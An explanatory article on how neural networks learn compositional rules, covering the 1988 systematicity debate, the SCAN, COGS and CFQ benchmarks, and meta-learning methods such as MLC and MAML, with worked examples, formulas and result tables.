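# How neural networks learn compositional rules: meta-learning and other routes to systematic generalisation

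## What a compositional rule is and how networks are tested on it

A person who knows "twice" and learns what "skip" means can understand "skip twice" without being taught the phrase, because "twice" after any verb means doing the action two times. "Twice" follows a compositional rule, which determines the meaning of a whole expression from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Much of ordinary language follows such rules, and so do arithmetic and programming languages.

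Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most present-day AI, start out without compositional rules and learn their behaviour from examples. Since the 1980s, researchers have argued over whether examples alone can teach a network these rules or only teach it to imitate them well on familiar kinds of input. This matters in practice because a learner who knows the rule for "twice" can apply it to a new verb after seeing the verb once, while a learner without the rule has to see the verb in many contexts. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) suspected that this difference partly explains why networks need very large training sets.

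### Systematicity, productivity and the argument of 1988

Two distinct properties of human language, systematicity and productivity, come up constantly in this debate. Systematicity means that anyone who can handle some combinations of known parts can also handle related ones. For example, a speaker who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Productivity means correctly handling expressions longer or more deeply nested than any met before, such as a sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, with one more clause added. A learner could be perfectly systematic with three-word sentences and still fail at the fourth nested clause.

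In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set the terms of the debate with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a network of simple interconnected units. They thought productivity counted against connectionism, but they rested their case on systematicity. The argument from productivity assumes that people could in principle understand infinitely many sentences. An opponent can reject that assumption, because no one ever understands more than a finite number, and leading connectionists had already replied that people do badly on heavily nested sentences. The argument from systematicity doesn't need the assumption, because systematicity shows up even in three-word sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated it with a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat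 is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can always say the other.

The notation aRb means that a stands in relation R to b. In a symbolic system, the representation of aRb literally contains symbols for a, R and b in a certain arrangement, so any system that can build it also has the parts needed for bRa and the means of joining them. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed, a single unit could represent aRb as a whole, and its presence did not affect which other units existed. A network that could represent aRb but not bRa was therefore as possible as one that could represent both. Yet people do not seem to have minds with such gaps, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called "punctate" minds, and they were prepared to bet that animals do not either. The symbolic theory predicts that such minds will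 not occur, whereas under the network theory their absence is a coincidence.

The prediction holds only by default. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, note that one can deliberately build a symbolic system with gaps, for example by splitting the terms into two classes and allowing only members of one class in first position. But this requires an extra clause in the definition, whereas gaps arise in a network without any such addition.

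Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could behave systematically, since one could build networks that have an aRb unit only if they also have a bRa unit. They asked what mechanism makes every mind systematic. They did not object to networks as a description of how a brain carries out a symbolic system, a concession that *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) also stresses. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference between systematic behaviour and an explanation of it with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A plain list of the four gives flawless behaviour, and may even be the most efficient way to store so small a language, but it doesn't explain why every speaker has exactly these four sentences.

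A perfect test score would therefore not be enough to meet the 1988 demand, while a network that scores badly fails even the weaker test of behaviour. Most experiments since then have tested behaviour. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) presents a training method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), as a successful answer to the challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas dispute that claim.

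### A small language, worked through

Testing a learner for compositional rules is easiest in a language whose rules are all known to the experimenter. In 2023, Lake and Baroni created such a language for an experiment on people. Its inputs are strings of made-up words and its outputs are rows of coloured circles. An interpretation grammar, which is an ordered list of rewrite rules, turns each input into its output.

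Some of the words are primitives, words that stand for one output symbol each. "Dax" is RED, "wif" is GREEN and "lug" is BLUE. The others are function words, which transform the outputs of the words next to them. With double brackets for "the output of", the rules are:

- ⟦u₁ fep⟧ → ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧
- ⟦u₁ blicket u₂⟧ → ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₂⟧ ⟦u₁⟧
- ⟦x₁ kiki x₂⟧ → ⟦x₂⟧ ⟦x₁⟧

The letter u stands for a single primitive, and x for a string of any length. So "dax fep" gives RED RED RED, "wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN, and "dax kiki lug" gives BLUE RED, because "kiki" reverses the order of its two sides.

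Now take "wif blicket dax kiki lug". "Kiki" applies last, which means that everything on either side of it gets its output before "kiki" swaps the two results. On paper one therefore begins by splitting the string at "kiki":

1. ⟦wif blicket dax kiki lug⟧ → ⟦lug⟧ ⟦wif blicket dax⟧, by the rule for "kiki", with x₁ = "wif blicket dax" and x₂ = "lug".
2. ⟦lug⟧ → BLUE.
3. ⟦wif blicket dax⟧ → ⟦wif⟧ ⟦dax⟧ ⟦wif⟧, by the rule for "blicket".
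4. ⟦wif⟧ ⟦dax⟧ ⟦wif⟧ → GREEN RED GREEN.

The output is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. A learner who thought that "kiki" applied first would turn "dax kiki lug" into BLUE RED, put a GREEN on either side and answer GREEN BLUE RED GREEN. The meanings of the separate words don't rule this out, but the correct grammar does, because "blicket" accepts only a single primitive on each side and "dax kiki lug" is not one. A learner who sees only examples has to infer that restriction too, and Lake and Baroni included examples that settled the order. Where two rules fit the same string, the one listed earlier applies, although this never happens in the strings they used.

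### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. Words enter the network as vectors, or lists of numbers, which also change during training.

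Training starts from random weights. For each example a program compares the network's output with the correct one and computes a loss $L$, a number that grows with the error. It then works out how $L$ would change if each weight $w$ moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. In 2017 Lake and Baroni trained each network for 100,000 steps with a refined version of it, using a learning rate of 0.001. Nothing in the procedure refers to rules, and all weights that get the training examples right count as equally good.

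These tasks all turn one sequence into another, so the networks used for them are sequence-to-sequence networks. An encoder converts the input into vectors, and a decoder produces the output one symbol at a time, taking each symbol it has produced as part of its next input. In older recurrent networks, the encoder processes the words one after another and keeps a running summary of the command. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, process all the words together and rely on attention. For each position in the sequence, an attention head computes a score for every position and converts the scores into proportions $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. Position $i$ then receives the mixture $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector carrying information from position $j$. For example, at the word "twice", a head might give most of the total to the verb just before it. A transformer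 stacks several layers, each with several heads. The one Lake and Baroni used in 2023 was small, with eight heads per layer, three layers each in the encoder and decoder, and about 1.4 million weights.

A transformer can use both information stored in its weights during training and information in its input. If the input contains worked examples, such as "dax → RED", attention lets them affect the answer to a new string that follows. Learning a task this way, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. The ordinary networks in the tests below had no examples in their input, so anything they had learned about a word had to be stored in their weights.

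### SCAN: new verbs, new phrases, longer commands

SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2017 and published at a conference in 2018, pairs simple commands with sequences of actions. "Jump" gives JUMP, "jump left" gives a left turn and a JUMP, and "jump around right" gives a right turn and a JUMP, repeated four times. "Thrice" repeats a command three times, "and" joins two commands, and "after" reverses their order, much as "kiki" does. The 20,910 commands are built from thirteen words, and each has exactly one correct output, built from six actions. Networks are scored by exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct in every symbol.

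The important choice is how the experimenter splits the commands between training and test. Lake and Baroni tried 180 recurrent designs on three kinds of split. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) then tested the network that had done best overall on new splits, which hold back a phrase pattern from training instead of a verb.

| Split | In training | In the test | Best mean accuracy |
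|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| Add jump | "Jump" alone; other verbs in every combination | "Jump" in combination | 1.2% |
| Around right | Everything except verbs followed by "around right" | Verbs followed by "around right" | 2.46% |

The random split is easy because nearly every fragment of a test command has already appeared somewhere in training, even when training includes only 4 per cent of the commands. Accuracy with that 4 per cent was about 93 per cent. In the 1990s the philosopher Robert Hadley distinguished between grades of systematicity, the weakest of which covers new sentences whose words have already appeared in all their grammatical positions. The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) tentatively puts SCAN's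 random split at that level.

The length split tests productivity. Networks did poorly on it partly because the decoder stopped too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced it to continue to the correct length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent.

The "add jump" test is the closest to the "skip twice" example. It tests systematic generalisation, which is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts, and the network failed almost completely. When "turn left" was the command trained in isolation instead, accuracy was 90.3 per cent. Lake and Baroni attributed the difference to the outputs. The action for a left turn occurs in the outputs of many other training commands ("walk left" starts with one), so the network had many examples of it in context. JUMP occurred only as the output for "jump" alone. The network's vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the one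 for "look" and 0.65 to the one for "walk", where 1 is the maximum, but no other vector had a similarity above 0.15 to the one for "jump". A learner with a rule for "twice" would need at most one combined command with "jump" in its training set, but the network's accuracy rose only gradually as more were added, to 38.3 per cent with 8 and 88.4 per cent with 32.

The around-right split rules out the difficulty of learning a new word as an explanation, because every word in it is familiar. The network had handled "right" and "around left" in thousands of training commands. When Loula and colleagues held back only "jump around right" and kept commands such as "walk around right" in training, accuracy was 98.43 per cent. When they held back every command containing "around right", it was 2.46 per cent. In a further experiment, training on "around right" with a single verb was enough for near-perfect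 transfer to "jump". So the network could substitute one verb for another inside a known pattern, but could not assemble the pattern from "around" and "right".

A network that scored about 90 per cent on "turn left" still gave the wrong output for "jump right and turn left", although it gave the right one for "jump right and turn left twice". It is hard to imagine a person making that mistake. Lake and Baroni also tried a small English-to-French translator, which trained on a thousand copies of "I am daxy" with its French equivalent. It then correctly translated only one of eight simple variations ("he is daxy"), but it translated all eight with "tired" in place of "daxy".

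Transformers did not solve the problem. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer on the same benchmark as a baseline. Its error rate was 0 per cent on the ordinary split and 99.27 per cent on add jump. It got 51.13 per cent of the "around right" commands wrong and every command with "opposite right", a shorter pattern of the same kind. The 2018 recurrent network had done better on "opposite right" than on "around right", getting 47.62 per cent of the "opposite right" commands correct. This reversal suggests that neither network had learned anything like the rule, and that their partial successes came from something else.

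Part of the failure, however, is due to how small SCAN is. It has only four verbs besides "turn", which is little evidence that verbs form a class. According to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), work from 2022 found that transformers come close to perfect accuracy on add jump once SCAN contains more verbs.

### COGS and CFQ: closer to real language

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) applies the test to a fragment of English. The network must translate each sentence into a logical formula. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that there is a cat and that it smiled. The test set covers 21 types of generalisation, each corresponding to a gap in the training set, with 1,000 sentences per type.

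Eighteen of the 21 types are lexical. They test a familiar word in a familiar structure in which it did not occur during training. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but is an object in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three types are structural. In one, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" are only objects in training but are subjects in the test. The other two nest clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that...") or phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table") to depths of 0 to 2 in training and 3 to 12 in the test. These two test productivity. The type with modified subjects is better described as systematic generalisation over whole phrases, although Lake and Baroni later classed all three as tests of productivity.

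The networks' accuracy on ordinary test sentences was 96 to 99 per cent. On the generalisation set, it was 35 per cent for the transformer and 16 and 32 per cent for two recurrent networks, and it varied by 6 to 8 points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The networks scored at or near zero on the structural types. On the nesting types, 90.3 per cent of errors came from ending the output too early, and the networks did as badly at depths of 3 to 5, which people can manage, as at greater depths. A transformer five times the size did no better. Training on a hundred examples of each new word instead of one helped, but only with the lexical types.

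This division has held up better than the overall scores. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalisation in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates, which a network can do without much grasp of structure. The ordinary transformer in Lake and Baroni's 2023 table had a lexical error rate of only 6.08 per cent. Judging by its overall score, Kim and Linzen's transformer must have got more than half of the lexical sentences wrong. The later network's much longer training probably explains a large part of the difference. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the logical formulas in the output that also strongly affect the scores. *Type Diversity* suggests that even the structural results may have been misleading, because the noun phrases in the COGS training set have unnaturally little variety, but it notes that its results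 do not show that more variety would bring transformers to a human level.

In SCAN and COGS, a person decides which combinations to hold back from training. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) used a measurement to choose them instead, in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. Their benchmark, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), has 239,357 English questions, each paired with a database query that the network must produce. A program generated the questions from 443 rules, compared with 38 in SCAN, and recorded which rules went into each one. The rules are called atoms, and the ways they combine are called compounds. If training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" has familiar atoms in a new compound.

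A good split keeps the atoms alike in training and test and makes the compounds as different as possible. To measure likeness, Keysers and colleagues took each item's frequency in training, $p_i$, and in the test, $q_i$. They raised the first to a power $\alpha$ and the second to the power $1-\alpha$, multiplied the two, and added up the products over all items:

$$\text{likeness} = \sum_i p_i^{\alpha} \, q_i^{1-\alpha}$$

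This sum, known as the Chernoff coefficient, is 1 when the two sets of frequencies are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. Divergence is one minus this number. Atom divergence uses $\alpha = 0.5$, which weights training and test frequencies equally. Compound divergence uses $\alpha = 0.1$, so it depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, because a frequency of 0.01 raised to the power 0.1 is about 0.63, while a frequency of zero stays zero. An algorithm then searched for splits with an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and the highest compound divergence it could reach, around 0.7.

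The transformer scored 98.5 per cent on random splits of CFQ but 17.9 per cent on the splits with maximum compound divergence. On SCAN, the same procedure took it from 100 to 1.1 per cent. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, and the divergence explained over 80 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained at most 22 per cent. Examples on the two sides of such a split look much alike to a human reader, so the measure seems to capture a real difficulty for these networks. It does not separate systematic generalisation from productivity, because the splits mix new combinations with somewhat longer ones.

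### Where a preference for rules can come from

The training set of the add-jump split fits more than one account of "twice". The word could repeat whatever action comes before it, or it could repeat walking, running, looking and turning but have some unknown effect on jumping. Which account a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. People favour the general rule, but ordinary training on these benchmarks evidently did not instil the same preference in networks.

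The preference for compositional rules can come from four sources. The first is training the network on a long series of small languages, each with its own rules, so that inferring rules from a few examples is the only strategy that keeps working. Lake and Baroni suggested this in 2017, and MLC is the developed form of the idea. The second is the network's design, which can, for example, keep a word's identity separate from its role in the sentence. The third is the training data, if a program cuts up the examples and recombines the pieces to add missing combinations such as "jump twice". The fourth is a set of explicit rules. The system infers a grammar or a program from the examples and an ordinary interpreter applies it, so a symbolic system of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn defended does the combining.

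Versions of these methods reach near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) points out that they need extra training data, or they change the network so drastically that nobody has yet shown the result to work beyond the benchmarks.

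## Meta-learning on many small grammars

The loss in standard SCAN training does not favour weights that will later succeed on "jump twice" over weights that will fail. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, call this the Problem of Incentive and Practice. In their view, researchers have underestimated neural networks by testing them on skills that training neither rewarded nor exercised. They see the same problem in catastrophic forgetting, where, for example, a network learns to recognise animals, then loses that skill while learning handwritten characters. During the second stage, its loss does not depend on how well it recognises animals, so training does nothing to preserve the skill. Engineers usually respond by adding a hand-designed correction, such as a penalty for changing old weights. Irie and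 Lake propose training the network directly on the desired behaviour.

Meta-learning replaces one large training set with a long series of small learning problems, called episodes. Each episode has a few study examples that follow one hidden grammar, and some queries, which are new inputs from the same grammar. The network trains on its answers to the queries, so the training loss measures how well it generalises from a few examples to new combinations. Lake and Baroni's MLC applies this idea to compositional rules.

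### How MLC trains a network

MLC gets its grammars from a meta-grammar, a procedure that generates interpretation grammars at random. Each grammar has four primitives and three function words, chosen at random from eight made-up words. The procedure pairs each primitive with a random colour from a set of six. For each function word, it decides at random whether the word takes one argument or two, and whether each argument must be a single primitive or can be a string of any length. A function word that takes one argument comes after it, and one that takes two stands between them. The procedure then defines the function's output as a random sequence of at most eight items, each of which is the output of one of the arguments. Every grammar also has the same last rule, which joins the outputs of neighbouring strings from left to right.

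Lake and Baroni give this example of a randomly generated function:

⟦u₁ lug x₁⟧ → ⟦x₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦x₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧ ⟦u₁⟧

If "tufa" is PURPLE and "wif" is GREEN in the same grammar, then "tufa lug wif" gives GREEN PURPLE GREEN PURPLE PURPLE. But in the language with "dax fep" and "wif blicket dax", "lug" was a primitive meaning BLUE.

Training then goes as follows:

1. A program samples a grammar from the meta-grammar.
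2. It generates 14 study examples and 10 queries that follow the grammar, with inputs and outputs of at most eight symbols each.
3. It joins one query and all 14 study examples into a single string, with special symbols to separate them, and feeds the string to the network. The network never receives the rules.
4. The network produces an output one symbol at a time, and the program compares it with the grammar's answer.
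5. After every 25 episodes, gradient descent adjusts the weights.
6. The program works through 100,000 episodes in this way and goes over the whole set 50 times, which makes 200,000 adjustments.
7. The weights are then frozen. In the test, the network receives study examples and a query from a grammar that was absent from training, and has to answer from its input alone.

The network is the small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

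$$\sum_{\text{episodes}} \; \sum_{(x,\,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid S, x)$$

where $S$ stands for the study examples of an episode, $x$ for a query and $y$ for its correct output. The term $p_\theta(y \mid S, x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the whole output, which equals the product of the probabilities it assigns to each correct symbol in turn. Ordinary training maximises $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ instead, with no study examples in the input and one grammar throughout.

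Lake and Baroni added an easier task by using each study example as an extra query. The network could answer by finding the same string among the study examples and copying its output. It could do this without grasping the rules, but it had to look things up in its input, and Lake and Baroni considered the task important for successful training. To model how people respond, they also trained a second version of MLC, replacing the grammar's answer with a typical human mistake for a fifth of the queries.

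Two control experiments indicate that success depends heavily on having the study examples in the input. Lake and Baroni trained the same transformer in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples of their test grammar. It answered none of the 10 queries correctly in any of ten runs, even though they kept the weights from each run with the lowest loss on the test itself, an advantage no other model had. Training a transformer on all 100,000 episodes before the 14 examples, still without study examples in its input, did not improve accuracy. The best MLC run, which had the same data in the form of episodes, answered all 10 queries correctly.

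### Why the meanings have to change

Because the grammar changes in every episode, a network cannot keep its loss low by storing the meaning of each word in its weights, as the ordinary SCAN networks did. Half of the eight words are primitives in any given grammar, and each primitive has one of six colours, so "dax" means RED in only about one episode in twelve. In the others it means another colour, works as a function word or does not occur. The network therefore has to infer what "dax" means from the study examples each time.

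This argument covers only what changes between episodes. The network can still store in its weights whatever stays the same. For example, a function word in the meta-grammar never comes before its first argument, and as Goodale and Mascarenhas point out, a function's output always has between two and eight symbols. The test grammar shares these properties. Lake and Baroni excluded it from training, along with every copy that differed only in its words and colours, but a training grammar could still contain one of its rules, such as the one that triples a colour. A perfect score on this test therefore shows that the network can infer a new set of rules of a familiar kind. Lake and Baroni report that their best run could also infer some rules that were absent from training, whereas *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) reports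 that accuracy drops when a rule changes a property that the meta-grammar keeps fixed.

### Shuffling the words of SCAN and COGS

SCAN has a single grammar, so it doesn't provide different languages to practise on. Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, created them by keeping SCAN's grammar and shuffling the meanings of its verbs between episodes. In one episode, for example, "jump" might mean LOOK and "walk" might mean RUN. The four verbs can be matched with the four actions in 24 ways, and Lake trained on all of them except the one SCAN uses.

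His network was an earlier design than MLC's, a recurrent network with a separate memory for the study examples. It turned each study input into one vector, the key, and each study output into another, the value. For every word of the query, it then compared the word's vector with all the keys and retrieved a mixture of the values:

$$M = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right)V$$

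The rows of $Q$ represent the words of the query, the rows of $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values, and $m = 200$ is the length of the vectors. Softmax turns scores into proportions. This is the attention that transformers use, applied to a list of whole examples. A decoder produced the output from the retrieved mixtures, and no weights changed during the test.

For the add-jump test, Lake gave the memory network only four study examples, the four verbs with their true meanings, and it got 99.95 per cent of the commands with "jump" right. An ordinary recurrent network got 0.03 per cent. The comparison favours the memory network, though, because it had seen the test commands during training with shuffled outputs, and in some episodes "jump" even had its true meaning while other verbs were shuffled. Lake therefore ran a stricter test that added 20 invented verbs and 20 invented actions to the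 language and never paired "jump" with JUMP during training. The memory network still got 98.71 per cent right. An ordinary network trained on all 24 verbs, with "jump" only in isolation, got 12.26 per cent, so the extra verbs alone did little for this kind of network.

In the small version of the experiment, removing the copying task reduced accuracy from 99.95 to 5.43 per cent. Without it, the network typically learned the words whose meanings never changed, such as "twice", but did not learn to look up the verbs in its memory. With 24 verbs, the network reached 99.48 per cent without the copying task, presumably because there were so many possible meanings that it could not lower its loss much without using the memory.

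MLC uses a similar shuffle on SCAN but draws all its examples from the training set of the split being tested. In 95 per cent of episodes, a program shuffles the words "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right" among themselves, and separately shuffles the six output actions. Other words, including "twice" and "around", keep their meanings, so the network can store them. Each episode has 10 study examples and 2 queries, one of which is a copy of a study example. At test time nothing is shuffled, and on the add jump split one study example is always "jump" with its output JUMP.

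Besides stopping the network from memorising, the shuffle can put "jump" in the kind of combination that the split was designed to hold back. For example, "walk twice" with the output WALK WALK can become "jump twice" with the output LOOK LOOK. By chance, "jump" will sometimes occur there with its true meaning, since the procedure that Lake and Baroni describe does not rule this out. The network still has to work out the meaning from the study examples, but its training includes more combinations than the original split allows.

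COGS needed more preparation because its vocabulary is much larger. Lake and Baroni shuffled words only within classes: 406 common nouns, 103 proper nouns, 22 verbs like "give", and 21 verbs in the infinitive. They chose study examples that together contained every shuffled word in the query. They also occasionally replaced a common noun and its article with a name, so that the network would practise substituting one kind of noun for the other.

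Eight study examples from COGS can total about 1,500 symbols, and an encoder that compares every symbol with every other would make over two million comparisons. MLC avoids this by pairing the query with each study example separately. The encoder then processes eight strings of at most about 200 symbols each, making about 320,000 comparisons. The decoder attends to all eight results together, each labelled with the study example it came from.

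The table gives the share of test outputs that were wrong.

| Test | Ordinary transformer | Lake's memory network | MLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, add jump | 99.27% | 0.05% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, around right | 51.13% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, opposite right | 100% | not tested | 0.06% |
| SCAN, length | not reported | 83.36% | 100% |
| COGS, 18 lexical types | 6.08% | not tested | 0.87% |
| COGS, 3 structural types | not reported | not tested | 100% |

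MLC did slightly worse than the ordinary transformer on test items similar to the training data (0.34 against 0.12 per cent wrong on COGS), but this loss is much smaller than the gains on new combinations. The improvement is smaller on COGS than on SCAN because the ordinary transformer already did well on the lexical types.

The network fails completely on length and on new sentence structures because its training gives it no practice at either. Shuffling words changes their meanings but never makes a sentence longer or gives it a new structure. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query is unlike the study examples in that episode, but that it does not enable a standard network to handle new kinds of episode. In their coloured-circle language, the training episodes did include queries with longer outputs than any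 study example, and MLC got 77.8 per cent of such queries right when they sampled its answers.

Practice at lengthening does not always help, however. In 2019, Lake put SCAN commands with fewer than 12 actions among the study examples and used commands with 12 to 22 actions as queries, so every episode required the network to go from shorter commands to longer ones. On the test commands, which need at least 24 actions, it got 16.64 per cent right, compared with 7.71 per cent for the ordinary network. The network had both the incentive and the practice that Irie and Lake call for, yet its skill barely extended beyond the lengths it had practised. Irie and Lake acknowledge that meta-learning relies on networks' ability to handle new cases similar to their training data, so it shares their weakness on dissimilar cases.

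Another objection is that the experimenter must already know a good deal about the answer. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) points out that meta-learning for SCAN requires a family of grammars known to be close in structure to the test grammar. The objection is weaker for MLC's shuffles, which need only the training set and a list of interchangeable words. Lake and Baroni think a learner could find such word classes from the contexts in which words occur, but they took the classes as given. Irie and Lake also count the hand-made episodes among the limits of the approach.

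### Meta-learning that keeps changing the weights

Other researchers have used a different kind of meta-learning, in which the network still learns by gradient descent when it meets a new task. The standard method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. MAML looks for good starting weights. In each episode it makes a temporary copy of the network, trains the copy on the episode's study examples, and measures the copy's loss on the queries. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will do better after the same amount of training. With a single training step per episode, the two calculations are

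$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{study}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta L_{\text{query}}(\theta')$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the copy's weights after training, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the two learning rates, and $\nabla$ for the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The second calculation goes back through the first, so it asks how the starting point affects the result of learning. Suppose a certain weight should be 1 for half of the tasks and 3 for the other half. A starting value of 2 suits neither, but a few steps will take it to either one.

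MAML stores what it learns about a new grammar in its weights, which change again for each task, while MLC holds it only in the network's activity while the study examples are in the input. Goodale and Mascarenhas see MLC as the more limited of the two, and suggest that it is more accurately called a kind of pretraining, because it has one level of learning where MAML has two. They stress that a frozen network has no vector for a word outside its vocabulary and cannot learn one, whereas a MAML network can be given an extra vector and train it along with the rest. Lake and Baroni accept that their MLC network cannot produce new symbols, although they suggest a mechanism for copying them from the study examples. Irie and Lake prefer methods like MLC because a network that reads its examples can acquire a whole learning procedure, while MAML learns only the starting weights and leaves the learning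 itself to gradient descent. They add that such methods often work better in practice if the network is powerful enough.

Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, adapted MAML to a single training set with a single grammar. At each step they drew a random batch of examples, A, and then a second batch, B, of examples similar to those in A. The network trained on the combined loss

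$$L(\theta) = L_A(\theta) + L_B\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_A(\theta)\big)$$

The second term is the loss on B after a training step on A. If the model only memorises long phrases from A in that step, the loss on B will barely fall, because B arranges the same words differently. The choice of B therefore determines what kind of learning the method favours. For "The girl changed a sandwich beside the table", a measure that counts differing words picks sentences such as "The girl rolled a drink beside the table". A measure that compares the structure of the sentences' logical formulas picks "A sandwich changed", which shares more of the original's meaning.

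The structural measure worked best on COGS, where it raised a transformer's accuracy on the generalisation set from 58.6 to 66.7 per cent and a recurrent network's from 34.5 to 41.0 per cent. When Conklin and colleagues chose B at random, the transformer still reached 64.4 per cent, so most of its gain came from the two-step training rather than the similarity between the batches. On the three SCAN splits with maximum compound divergence, the largest gain was the recurrent network's rise from 27.4 to 47.6 per cent on one split, and the transformer stayed below 7 per cent on all three. These improvements are modest compared with MLC's on the lexical tests, but the method doesn't require shuffling meanings or a list of word classes.

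McCoy and Griffiths (2023; journal version 2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used MAML to give a network the preferences of a Bayesian learner. A Bayesian learner is a program that starts with a probability for each possible rule and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Theirs gives higher starting probabilities to rules with shorter definitions. Each rule defines a formal language, which is a set of strings such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. McCoy and Griffiths sampled thousands of these languages from the starting probabilities and ran MAML on a recurrent network, with one language per episode. They also tried transformers, but transferring the preferences worked less well.

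The network was tested on 56 languages that were new to it, with between 1 and 10,000 example strings for each. It learned from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. It took at most 2.5 minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week.

They then trained the same network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. Its vocabulary grew from at most 10 symbols to 17,096 words, which MLC's frozen network could not have managed. On the full corpus, the earlier practice on formal languages made almost no difference to next-word prediction. The network's perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, was 19.67, against 19.75 for an ordinary network. With a small network and one thirty-second of the corpus, the gap was larger, at 51.2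 against 57.4. The network with meta-learning was also better at most tests of repeated structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The formal languages had included repetition, so practice on them would be expected to help here. It did better on some other grammatical tests and worse on others, with no clear pattern.

Whether MAML passed on a preference for simple rules is disputed. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that it only gave the network good starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network for 6 to 15 passes through each language's examples. When Well and colleagues trained it for about 55, its loss on new strings rose while its loss on the training strings fell, and a learner with a lasting preference for simple rules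 should not get worse with more training. They also objected to the original score because it covers only a language's 25 most frequent strings, many of which the network has usually seen.

Their clearest case is the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, in which the number of Bs must equal the number of As. After 1,000 training strings with at most 16 As, the network stopped at the right point for strings with up to 38 As but failed on every longer string, stopping earlier and earlier. The Bayesian learner found the rule, which works at any length. More data hardly helped the network, which reached only 45 As after 100,000 strings. Recurrent networks of this type can count exactly, so the training had evidently not led to the rule. Well and colleagues examined just one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths had published, although they expected the others to behave similarly. The network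 still has an advantage over an ordinary network when examples are few, but, like networks tested on SCAN and COGS, it has trouble with strings longer than those in training.

### Compositional-ARC: the same method with shapes

Irie and Lake named the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, as a natural candidate for meta-learning. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a transformation from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They warned that ARC might have too few training puzzles. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) addresses this by generating 100,000 simpler puzzles from five kinds of transformation: moving an object, rotating it, reflecting it, extending it and changing its colour.

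Each episode has its own hidden rules, which assign a transformation to each of three cues. For example, every L-shaped object might move down one cell, every green object might flip horizontally, and any object that shares its grid with a grey diagonal object might grow upwards by a row. An object with more than one cue undergoes all the corresponding transformations. The 12 study examples consist of two for each single cue and two for each pair. The query is an object with all three cues, and the network must produce the whole 10 by 10 grid correctly.

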